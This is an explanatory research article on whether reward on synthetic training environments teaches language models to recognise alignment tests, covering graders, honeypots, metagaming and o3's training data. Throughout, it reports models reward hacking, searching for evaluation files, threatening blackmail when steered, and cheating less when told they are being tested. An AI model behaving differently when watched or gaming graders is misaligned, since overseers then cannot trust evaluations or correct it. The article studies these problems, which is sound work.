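# Does training on synthetic reinforcement-learning environments teach language models to recognise tests?

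## What are synthetic training environments, and what counts as recognising a test?

A synthetic environment is an artificial task setting that developers use to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers also test their models in artificial settings, and newer models more often write, in their reasoning before answering, that they are probably being tested. Some researchers suspect that the training causes these remarks, because a model rewarded on many thousands of artificial tasks may have learned what such tasks look like. The main rival view is that more capable models notice more in general, including signs of a test.

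Suppose that a coding agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and edit files, starts work in the code repository of a fictional parcel company. Its instruction, written like a note from a colleague, is to fix a bug that makes delivery dates come out a day early for customers in some time zones. The agent lists the files, finds the function that converts dates, runs the few tests it can see, changes four lines and reports that the bug is gone. A program then copies in more tests, which the agent never saw, and runs them against the edited code. The attempt scores 1 if all of these tests pass and 0 otherwise.

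### The parts of an environment

The instruction is the prompt. The tools (a file editor and a command line) determine what the agent can do, and the simulated data is what it finds in the environment, here the invented company's code. The grader is the program that runs the hidden tests, and the reward is the number it outputs. When tests can't show whether the work is good, the grader may be a second language model that scores the attempt against a written rubric.

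Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for a 2026 article in the research institute Epoch AI's newsletter, and they describe environments with much the same parts. One example is a repository frozen at a particular commit (a saved version of the code) with a failing test suite. Others imitate commercial software. In a copy of Airbnb's site, the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates. In a copy of Excel, it must build a pivot table that the grader compares with a reference. Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check, and office work such as expense reports is now a major area of growth.

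Reinforcement learning turns scores into changes in the model by comparing attempts. Suppose the model tries the parcel-company task eight times and passes twice, for an average reward of 0.25. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average, $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, so the two passing attempts get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) The update then raises the probability of the tokens, or word fragments, in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failures, in proportion to the weights. In this simple form, the weight applies to the whole attempt, so the edit that fixed the bug gets the same weight as the habit of running the visible tests first, or a brief guess about what the hidden tests contain.

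If all eight attempts get the same score, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Environment builders therefore aim for tasks that the model sometimes solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 tries.

Because the market is largely closed to outsiders, spending is easier to estimate than the number of environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Their interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, so a billion dollars would buy between half a million and five million tasks. That assumes Anthropic spends the amount it discussed and none of it goes on the simulated applications, which cost about $20,000 for a simple website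 replica and around $300,000 for a good imitation of a product like Slack. One start-up employee estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one, so a model has probably seen far more staged tasks in training than in tests.

A grader measures a proxy for what the developer cares about, so an agent can collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The agent in the parcel company might write code that returns the right dates for the inputs it expects in the tests and leave the bug in place for all other inputs. If it guesses the test inputs correctly, it scores 1. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One described models that search for a published solution or check out future commits, which are later versions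 of the repository that already contain the fix. Barber and Denain add that models have become better at not doing this over the past year, but that it remains a top concern.

A model can reward hack without recognising that it is in a test. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to a model in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models tried to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that OpenAI found models searching for hidden files or evaluation code and inspecting network settings, but did not conclude in its disclosure that the models knew they were being tested. An agent can look for a scoring script because scoring scripts have been useful to it, without having any view on whether the task is real.

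### Where training and testing overlap

The same artificial environment can be used for both training and testing. Barber and Denain list three uses for a single environment: reinforcement learning, benchmarking and producing example answers. An alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended rather than what it can do, has much the same elements as the parcel company example. The agent works for a fictional firm, reads placeholder emails, and reaches a clear decision point, such as whether to delete an audit log. A scorer then reviews what it did. Researchers call the scenario a honeypot when it offers a tempting chance to misbehave.

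OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the features that give such scenarios away, which are inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem placed to test a particular behaviour. Training environments have similar flaws. A researcher at an AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that website clones are usually buggy and hastily built with an AI coding tool.

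Training environments and evaluations differ most plainly in how their scores are used. A training score is used to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An evaluation score instead informs people's decisions, such as whether to release the model. A coding environment typically rewards code that passes its tests and gives little weight to how the model behaves along the way, which is what an alignment evaluation measures. A training task that the model always passes is useless, whereas a honeypot in which the model never misbehaves is good news, provided the model would have behaved the same way outside it.

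Reinforcement learning comes late in training, and a model could learn to recognise tests at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a large amount of text, including much that has been written about testing AI. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, without a grader scoring new attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes its own attempts and a program checks them, as in the parcel company example. Barber and Denain report that developers also use successful attempts from environments for supervised training, so a model may have learned from attempts in many synthetic environments before its reinforcement learning begins.

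### What counts as recognition

Much of the literature uses "evaluation awareness" loosely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines it as recognising an evaluation and changing behaviour as a result. But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and it can recognise one without saying so. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether a model can tell tests from real use, whether it says it is being tested, and whether it changes its behaviour. Each measurement misses different things.

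Researchers measure test recognition by showing a model transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asking it which are which. They need the real transcripts because a model that labels everything a test will catch every test. Even a good result can mislead when tests are rare. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is a test, and that a model correctly labels 90% of the tests but also labels 5% of the real conversations as tests. Less than 2% of the conversations it labels as tests will be tests, so its labels are a poor basis for any strategy. The method also prompts the model to consider whether it is looking at a test. A model that answers correctly when asked may never consider this during a task, and one that does may rely on clues that a finished transcript lacks. Models can also recognise tests that are not about alignment. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude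 Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Verbalised evaluation awareness is easier to count. A second model, the judge, reads the tested model's written reasoning and flags passages in which the model says it is, or may be, in a test. The judge cannot detect recognition that the model does not write down. For the case studies in a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model did not state that it was in an evaluation, and called that precaution "far from enough". The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's periodic assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, cites studies in which models left important information out of their reasoning.

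The count can also rise for reasons that have little to do with recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such remarks than for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals, and to new ways of phrasing them, than to any large change in how the model reasons about tests. Conversely, the count could fall because awareness has become less visible rather than less common. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, warned in a talk that no clear remedy avoids this risk (Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*).

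Researchers can look for recognition that a model doesn't state by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as "this is a test", from the model's internal activations. But the probe may be responding to something that accompanies tests, such as stilted prose, and a concept can be present without affecting what the model does. In at least one open model, probe readings also correlate poorly with what the model says. In steering, researchers add or remove the concept and watch whether behaviour changes. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never threatened blackmail in a scenario where earlier Claude models sometimes had. The model sometimes did threaten blackmail when researchers switched off its internal patterns for words like "fake" and "fictional". This is much better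 evidence of cause than a probe reading, though it is imperfect because a model without a working concept of fiction may interpret the whole story differently.

Anthropic now combines some of these tools. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of test recognition connect to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts. The score thus mixes recognition with its influence, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of that influence. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test could get the same score as one that becomes more reckless.

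A measure of evaluation gaming has to show which way a model's behaviour changes and by how much. Evaluation gaming means behaving differently because one believes one is being tested, so the natural way to measure it is to vary that belief and keep the rest of the scenario the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, dropped from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test also differs from letting it work that out, and the added line may act as a reminder to behave.

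OpenAI instead compared evaluations with real use. Unexpectedly, models with high rates of metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that part of the gap depends on what the model thinks the evaluation is for. For instance, a model that sees a warning as an obstacle it is meant to get round could well do worse in a test than in production. Models that scored better on the evaluation still tended to do better in production, so the evaluation remained somewhat useful.

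### Why the cause matters

Developers rely on alignment evaluations to argue that a model is safe to use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* observes that a model may present itself as more honest or cooperative than it would be in deployment if it infers that it must appear safe to be released. In its February report, Anthropic said the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments was that a model might reliably identify the test scenarios and act differently in them. Anthropic conceded that many of its tests are recognisably unrealistic. Its countermeasures included running most of the important evaluations both with and without steering the model away from believing it was being tested, giving the model the same system prompt and tools as in everyday internal use, and rejecting unrealistic turns as an automated auditor produced them. It judged the risk adequately managed for the time being,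 partly because it also had data from real use.

Outside reviewers were less confident in Anthropic's alignment tests. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which evaluation awareness might have weakened. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. An author at Redwood Research, a safety research group, accepted Anthropic's low-risk conclusion about Mythos Preview but found the evidence that its tests would have caught a misaligned model fairly weak.

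By August Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, so the change was not a judgement about evaluation awareness. But the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Kumari, Anthropic considers its measures of such awareness imperfect and plans to keep gathering evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after deployment. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic still treats evaluation awareness as only partly undermining its assessments. He argues that awareness would undermine the tests far more if a model were dangerously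 misaligned, which is the case the tests exist to catch.

The August edition also describes an experiment that bears directly on the cause. According to thezvi, researchers took an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it to seek reward in whatever episode it was in. It became much more aware of evaluations and graders, and it hacked more than before on a coding test called ImpossibleCode. When the researchers presented the same test as an evaluation of reward hacking, the model hacked significantly less, often reasoning that the evaluation called for restraint. Before this training, the change of framing had made no significant difference. So reinforcement learning can produce a model that works out what will be rewarded and does it, even when that is good conduct. But the researchers deliberately trained this model to seek reward, and ordinary training may have the same effect only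 weakly or not at all.

If training environments teach models to recognise tests, developers can change those environments, as they already do for other reasons. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Developers could also make their alignment tests very different from anything the model has trained on. Anthropic wrote in February that it expects evaluations that closely resemble the training environments to be somewhat worse at predicting behaviour in new circumstances. If models recognise tests because of their general capability, changing the environments will not help much. OpenAI gave some support to this explanation in December, when it wrote that models get better at spotting inconsistencies as they become more capable, and that environments convincing to one generation may look artificial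 to the next. If so, test designers have to make their tests more realistic for every new model, and may at some point fail to keep up.

The training-environment explanation is that rewarding models on large numbers of artificial, graded tasks teaches them to recognise such settings and to reason about whatever is scored there. The general-capability explanation is that models recognise tests more often because they have become better at inference of every kind, including inferring that they are being tested. Both causes could be at work, and the dispute is largely over how much each contributes.

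## How could reward on artificial tasks teach a model to recognise tests?

For training environments to be the cause, something about the way they reward a model has to make test recognition more common, or at least some habit that leads to it. The argument that they do has six steps:

1. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on very large numbers of artificial tasks, and a grader scores every attempt.
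2. These tasks have features that real work mostly lacks, and their graders do not always check exactly what the instruction asks for.
3. A model that picks up on such features, and above all one that works out what the grader will check, scores somewhat higher on average.
4. Reinforcement learning makes whatever precedes a high score more common, including reasoning about the grader.
5. The habit carries over to settings outside training, such as alignment evaluations.
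6. In an alignment evaluation, the habit leads the model to conclude that it is in a test.

If all six steps hold, test recognition should rise with training at any developer that works this way. Few people would dispute that developers train on artificial tasks, or that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever precedes reward. The weaker steps are the claims that attending to the grader increases reward and that this attention develops into recognition of tests.

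Hobbhahn makes the strongest version of this argument. In his November 2025 talk, he said that anyone who trains modern models on reinforcement-learning tasks should expect evaluation awareness by default, and that it isn't just the result of one or two companies specifying their environments badly. Part of his evidence is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose verbalised awareness rose during training to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Anthropic had removed parts of the training that accidentally encouraged such reasoning and, unlike with Sonnet 4.5, had used no honeypot-like prompts. Those prompts therefore can't fully explain the awareness. But Opus 4.5 was also a newer and more capable model, and if capability drives recognition, it could have reached the same level even if its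 environments contributed nothing.

His other evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to scheme. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* explains that the researchers put a written set of principles in the model's prompt, collected its attempts at the training scenarios, and kept those in which it behaved well and reasoned from the principles. They trained the model to imitate these attempts without the principles in the prompt, and then added reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn says that they also removed every attempt that contained evaluation awareness, and that awareness still rose over a very short training run. The model therefore can't have copied this awareness from its examples. But the scenarios were meant to teach the model not to act covertly, so they were much closer to an alignment evaluation than an ordinary coding task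 is.

Hobbhahn attributes the awareness in an early version of OpenAI's o3 to reinforcement learning on capability tasks, but the awareness in Sonnet 4.5 mostly to alignment fine-tuning. He says these might be different forms of situational awareness, so his "default" could be two separate effects, only one of which involves capability training.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) make a more cautious version of this claim in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They saw metagaming increase over part of o3's capability training and suggest that this kind of reasoning may be useful for getting high reward in general. They write that high-compute reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable models "might convergently select for metagaming", meaning that separate training runs would arrive at it independently. A model can metagame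 without thinking that its present situation is a test.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that the same two researchers co-wrote, makes a firmer prediction. It predicts that further reinforcement learning will make models more likely to discover and rely on tracking the grader's preferences, because that strategy scores well across many environments. It adds that models with more situational awareness can discover the strategy more readily even with the same amount of training. On this view, training and capability partly complement each other, because training rewards the strategy and capability determines how easily a model finds it.

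Reward on artificial tasks could teach a model to recognise tests in at least three ways. The model could learn the cues that mark artificial tasks, come to expect artificial tasks everywhere, or learn that guessing the grader's criteria earns reward. These explanations imply different predictions, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

### Learning the cues

Artificial tasks have giveaways, such as placeholder names, an inbox in which every email matters, or a code repository whose history stops just before the bug fix. In the parcel-company task, an agent might learn to associate a short bug report and a nearly empty test folder with hidden tests that check unusual dates. If attempts that act on this association pass more often, training strengthens it. Over many tasks, the model could form a broader internal category for artificial tasks like these, whether or not it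 has a word for them.

There is good evidence that models internally distinguish tests from deployment. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes probes that separate test prompts from deployment prompts in the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including real-world prompts of both types. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* identifies activations related to test awareness in several open-weight reasoning models and uses them to steer the models towards or away from it. Steering significantly changed safety-related behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, so the models make some use of the distinction. Neither result shows how the models acquired it, and they could have learned it in pretraining.

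A cue can also trigger a habit without the model recognising a test. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, separates fixed reflexes, which a model repeats whatever the context, from flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts to new evidence. He imagines a model whose training sandboxes all had the same trivial hole. The model might begin every later session with the command that exploited the hole, even on machines where it does nothing. Such a model responds to features of its training environments, but it would be odd to say it recognises a test.

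Cues learned in training are more useful for recognising an alignment evaluation when it resembles the training tasks. Nostalgebraist points out that someone who builds a training task has no reason to disguise it. The builder wants the model to know what the task is and to have some idea of what counts as success, so graded tasks may settle into stable, recognisable shapes. A designer of alignment tests wants them to go unrecognised and can change them whenever models catch on. If models learn cues from training, they should be best at spotting the tests that most resemble it, and should become less suspicious when designers remove the shared artefacts. They should also miss some obvious signs of a test because those signs never mattered in training. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although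 the camera images were not photorealistic. The models may have noticed and had no reason to mention it, but we would also expect this result if they had never learned the cue.

If cue learning were the main effect, models should get better at telling test transcripts from real ones as training goes on. In the o3 run, the model did not get significantly better at this, even though it remarked on alignment tests more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have changed the model's propensity to bring up tests but not its ability to recognise them. Sorting finished transcripts is an imperfect measure of that ability, but the result counts against cue learning as the main explanation for that run.

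### A shifted prior

A model could also become more suspicious without learning any new cue, simply because most of what it met in reinforcement learning was artificial. Bayes' rule shows what difference this would make. Let $A$ mean that a task is artificial, $R$ that it is real, and $c$ that some cue is present. The belief that a task with the cue is artificial should then be

$$P(A\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(c\mid A)\,P(A)+P(c\mid R)\,P(R)}.$$

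Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cue appears in 60% of artificial tasks and 2% of real ones. If the model's prior probability that a task is artificial is 0.1, seeing the cue raises it to $0.06/(0.06+0.018)\approx 0.77$, and not seeing it lowers it to about 0.04. With a prior of 0.9, the probability is about 0.996 with the cue and 0.79 without it. The averages in the last two columns follow from how often the cue appears in each kind of task.

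| Prior that a task is artificial | Belief with the cue | Belief without the cue | Average belief in artificial tasks | Average belief in real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

A model that had not learned the cue would keep its prior. With a prior of 0.1, learning the cue therefore raises average suspicion from 0.10 to 0.48 in artificial tasks and lowers it from 0.10 to 0.06 in real ones. Shifting the prior from 0.1 to 0.9 raises suspicion in both kinds of task, from 0.06 to 0.79 in real ones. So only the shifted prior predicts many false alarms in real use.

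It is unclear whether reinforcement learning would shift the prior in this way. Pretraining teaches base rates fairly directly, because a model that expects common things predicts text better. Reinforcement learning, in the simple form described earlier, only makes some attempts more likely and others less so, and no grader rewards a well-calibrated guess about how common artificial tasks are. But during training the assumption "this task is artificial" is always true and never lowers the reward. If it happens to occur in successful attempts, it can become a default because nothing corrects it. If developers later use those attempts as examples for supervised training, models trained on them would learn to imitate the assumption along with the rest of the text.

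Nostalgebraist finds it remarkable that this doesn't seem to have happened. He argues that, on the usual account of training, a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned to treat nearly every context as graded. Yet in his daily use it discusses software design and writes code without looking for a scoring function. Schoen objected in the comments that this gives too much weight to one person's experience, and that models do cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding. Both could be right, since a model can cheat in everyday work without mistaking it for a test. In samples of its real traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about one to three conversations or turns in ten thousand, fewer than a prior of 0.9 with weak cues would produce.

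However, a high prior could go unnoticed when real use contains strong cues, such as a long and messy project history or a user with a recognisable writing style. Nostalgebraist says, half-jokingly, that he does not exist in the graded world, so a model that recognises his prose can rule out a training task. If a feature is a thousand times more common in real use than in artificial tasks, seeing it lowers the model's probability that it is in an artificial task from 0.9 to just under 0.01. The high prior would then be noticeable only where such cues are scarce, for example in short prompts or automated requests with no person behind them. A low overall rate of false alarms is thus evidence against a high prior across ordinary use, but it leaves open whether the model assumes a test when it has few cues.

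### Reward for inferring the grader

The two previous mechanisms concern what a model believes about its situation. Training can also reward a model more directly for thinking about the tests, because the instruction rarely lists everything the grader checks. The parcel-company agent is told to fix delivery dates in some time zones, but the hidden tests might also require an error message in a certain format or an unchanged function name. An agent that considers what the tests are likely to contain will therefore sometimes pass when one that only follows the instruction would fail.

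The size of the incentive depends on how often the checks and the request come apart. In an invented example, the hidden checks depart from the literal request on 20% of tasks. A literal policy passes half of these, and a policy that reasons about the grader passes 70%. Both pass 60% of the remaining tasks. The expected rewards are

$$\text{literal: } 0.2\times 0.5+0.8\times 0.6=0.58$$

$$\text{reasons about the grader: } 0.2\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.6=0.62.$$

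Training favours the second policy only because of the 20% of tasks where the request and the checks differ. If a group of attempts is split evenly between the two policies, the average reward on such a task is 0.6. Under the GRPO weights described earlier, attempts that reason about the grader then get an average weight of +0.1, and literal attempts get −0.1. On the other tasks, both average weights are zero. The overall difference of 0.04 is small compared with the random variation between attempts, and it would take roughly 1,200 attempts of each kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error. But a consistent difference of this size can add up over a training run with hundreds of thousands of attempts.

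The advantage is also easy to lose. If thinking about the grader distracts the model enough to lower its pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 60% to 55%, its expected reward falls back to 0.58, which removes the incentive. Penalising long reasoning would also narrow the gap. The third premise is therefore an empirical claim about particular sets of environments, and it could be true at one developer and false at another.

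*demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* makes much the same argument in words, and adds that a model more capable than its evaluator can find more gaps between what a rubric rewards and what the rubric was meant to reward. More capable models would then gain more reward by thinking about the grader, even if their environments stayed the same.

An agent that departs from the literal request may still be serving the user. Hidden tests often check for things that the colleague who wrote the note would obviously have wanted, and an agent that infers what the colleague wants will pass them just as well as one that reasons about the grader. Reasoning about the grader gives an advantage only when the checks are arbitrary or mistaken. Højmark and colleagues stress that the two habits otherwise look the same from the outside. They compare the problem to a game-playing agent that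 learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. The usual remedy is to add more varied training tasks, but they doubt it would work here, because a model that correctly anticipates each new grader gets full marks on the new tasks too.

In the part of the o3 run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, they observed very low rates of successful reward hacking across all training environments, even as reasoning about grading increased. If reward caused this increase, it was probably reward for ordinary successes rather than cheating, where a good guess about the checks helped the model do what they required. Whether such reasoning is objectionable depends on the person who set the task. Nostalgebraist imagines two people who write nearly identical instructions. One thinks the model shouldn't consider the grading, and the other expects it to think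 about how the work will be assessed, but the model sees only the text. Schoen replied that the definition of metagaming is loose and could be better, but that it still describes something real, such as a model deciding against cheating because a monitor might see it.

### Does a model need to know that it is in a test?

Every task in reinforcement learning has a grader, so a policy that treats every task as graded is never wrong during training. A model can therefore learn to infer what a grader rewards without learning to detect whether there is one, and nothing directly rewards it for telling graded settings from ungraded ones.

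If anything, checking whether a task is graded slightly lowers the expected reward. Take the policy from the last example that reasons about the grader and earns 0.62, and suppose that a variant first decides whether the task is graded. It mistakes 5% of training tasks for real work and follows the literal request on those, earning 0.58. Its expected reward is $0.95\times 0.62+0.05\times 0.58=0.618$. (These numbers are again invented.) Comparing attempts within a group doesn't favour the check either, because they are all attempts at the same graded task. Training of this kind pushes a model to find out *what* the grader checks, but by itself gives it no push to find out *whether* a task is graded.

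*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that o3 seemed to be reasoning about the grader or the reward in almost all environments. The researchers first thought it was trying to work out whether a scenario was real or fake, or whether it was an alignment evaluation, but in the transcripts neither question seemed especially important in its reasoning. The model often identified an alignment evaluation correctly, kept reasoning at length, and then chose the misaligned action anyway. The researchers therefore built a minimal task in which the question of real or fake does not come up. The instruction asks for one kind of number, and a field in the prompt hints that another kind will score. The model increasingly favoured the hinted kind as capability training went on.

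The argument still has to explain how reasoning about graders leads to reasoning about tests. One possibility is spillover. A model that reasons about what a grader will reward assumes there is a grader. In a honeypot, which has no unit tests to guess at, a model with this habit may look for something else that could be scored and suspect that someone is testing its honesty. It would need a concept of an alignment test, which it could have from pretraining. Spillover fits the o3 results fairly well, since reasoning that mentioned alignment tests nearly always also concerned grading or oversight, but reasoning about grading or oversight often didn't mention alignment tests. Spillover doesn't require the model to get better at telling tests from real use, only to become more likely to bring up the possibility of a test.

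Recognising the type of task increases reward more directly when graders reward different behaviour on different tasks. In another invented example, 90% of training tasks are coding tasks that reward persistence and 10% are safety scenarios that reward restraint. A model that always persists passes 60% of the coding tasks and none of the safety scenarios, for an expected reward of 0.54. Suppose a second model sorts tasks correctly 90% of the time. It passes 60% of the coding tasks and all of the safety scenarios that it sorts correctly, and scores zero on any task it sorts wrongly. Its expected reward is $0.9\times 0.9\times 0.6+0.1\times 0.9=0.576$. Under these assumptions, sorting gives a higher expected reward than always persisting when it is right more than about 84% of the time.

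Even this only teaches the model to tell safety scenarios from coding tasks. A model that resists every opportunity to misbehave, staged or real, would get the full reward and also behave well in deployment. Distinguishing staged opportunities from real ones increases reward only if the same act is rewarded differently in the two. That can happen when an ordinary coding environment fails to catch a shortcut and so rewards it, while a safety scenario penalises the same shortcut. The model can then earn more reward by learning the signs that the safety scenario is staged, because it can use them to predict whether the shortcut will be penalised. The more closely developers' training scenarios resemble their alignment tests, the more of those signs the tests will share.

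Models can learn this sort of conditional rule. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models in four environments with built-in loopholes, one of which concerned compliance that depends on context. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. The researchers created the incentive on purpose, as with the reward-seeking version of Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training teaches such a rule.

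Other parts of training could also introduce a contrast with real use. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post speculated that developers follow automatically graded training with a stage in which judges assess the work as a whole, in contexts that look more like real use. Training on both could teach a model to behave ruthlessly in one kind of context and considerately in the other, and to tell the two apart. Nostalgebraist's own experience fits this idea, though he stresses that he hasn't studied it systematically. When he sets a model to raise a numerical score, it focuses narrowly on satisfying the letter of his criteria. When he puts the same criteria in the prompt as guidance, without a score, it uses its judgement. But another commenter noted that graded tasks also tend to be long runs with no human involved, so the model may be responding to the length of the run or the absence of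 a person rather than to being graded.

Recognising a test does not increase a model's reward if the checks match the request, or if the same behaviour scores best in every setting. It helps only a little if the grader's criteria are too complex to guess. A third commenter suggested that much of the normal, helpful behaviour of coding agents comes from training with such complex criteria, where the easiest way to score well is to do what a reasonable user would want.

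Recognising a test may even be useless to a model if it can't tell which behaviour is rewarded. In one *SayDo* episode, a model controlling a robot reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then noted that the operator's instruction was explicit, guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

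## What happened to o3 during reinforcement learning on capability tasks?

If reward on capability tasks makes a model think about tests, the effect should appear even without safety training. In a March 2026 report, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, through part of its reinforcement learning on capability tasks such as coding and mathematics. OpenAI had not yet given the model any safety or alignment training, and the run contained no alignment scenarios.

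The study grew out of the September 2025 paper on Apollo Research and OpenAI's anti-scheming experiment. The released o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", which affected how often it misbehaved. The researchers wanted to know when in training these remarks began, so they ran the same evaluations on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in the run. The alignment evaluations came from the 2025 paper and tested for behaviours including sabotage, deliberate underperformance and lying about results. The capability evaluations were hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. A judge model read the written reasoning and flagged metagaming, and the researchers separately counted how often the model stated that it was in an alignment test.

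Hobbhahn explains in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that the count of alignment-test remarks included only clear statements, for example that the model was being tested for honesty. A remark that the scenario might be a simulation didn't count, because the model uses "simulation" very loosely. Metagaming is a much broader category. In one scenario, the late checkpoint reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for a requirement. In another, it raised the concern that somebody could see it running code against instructions.

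### A tenfold rise

At the start of the run, o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of its attempts at the alignment evaluations. By the end, it did so in 20.6%. On the capability evaluations, the share stayed at zero. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming rose on both sets of evaluations.

The zero rate of alignment-test talk on the engineering tasks rules out that the model had learned to call everything an alignment test. It doesn't show that the model mistook those tasks for real work, because they were tests of something other than alignment. Together with the rise in metagaming on both kinds of task, the zero rate fits the spillover account, in which a general habit of reasoning about graders led to talk of alignment tests only where a scenario suggested one.

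o3 probably picked up the idea of an alignment test in pretraining, judging by its vocabulary. In the five alignment scenarios that the researchers studied more closely, it used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. It is unlikely to have learned that name from a coding task. METR had noticed something similar in GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, which sometimes wrongly attributed evaluations to Redwood Research.

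Other words changed their meaning during the run. Early on, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean something outside the story that monitors or scores the model. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. A judge model could easily miss remarks in this private shorthand, and would probably miss more of them late in the run, when the shorthand was more common. The true rise in metagaming may therefore be larger than the measured one.

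The fact that all this happened during capability training is only limited evidence that artificial graded tasks caused it. OpenAI did not train a second copy of o3 from the same starting point with the same computing power but without synthetic environments, or a copy on environments whose graders checked exactly what the instructions asked for. The model was presumably also becoming more capable, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya give no capability scores for the checkpoints, so nobody can compare the two trends from their data.

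But the model didn't improve at everything. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late checkpoint from the same run on IFEval, a standard benchmark for following instructions, and the late one did worse. A model can get better at drawing inferences while getting worse at following instructions, so this result doesn't rule out the general-capability explanation. It does suggest that the run changed what the model responded to as well as how much it could do.

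The evidence also comes from one line of models and from the company that built it. Hobbhahn says in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that Apollo had access to the models' hidden reasoning for about six months, so people outside OpenAI have read the transcripts. But they were co-authors rather than independent reviewers, and outsiders can't inspect the training environments or the internal engineering tasks. OpenAI reports that metagaming also increased in more recent runs, so the increase is less likely to be an accident specific to o3, but it gives no figures for those runs.

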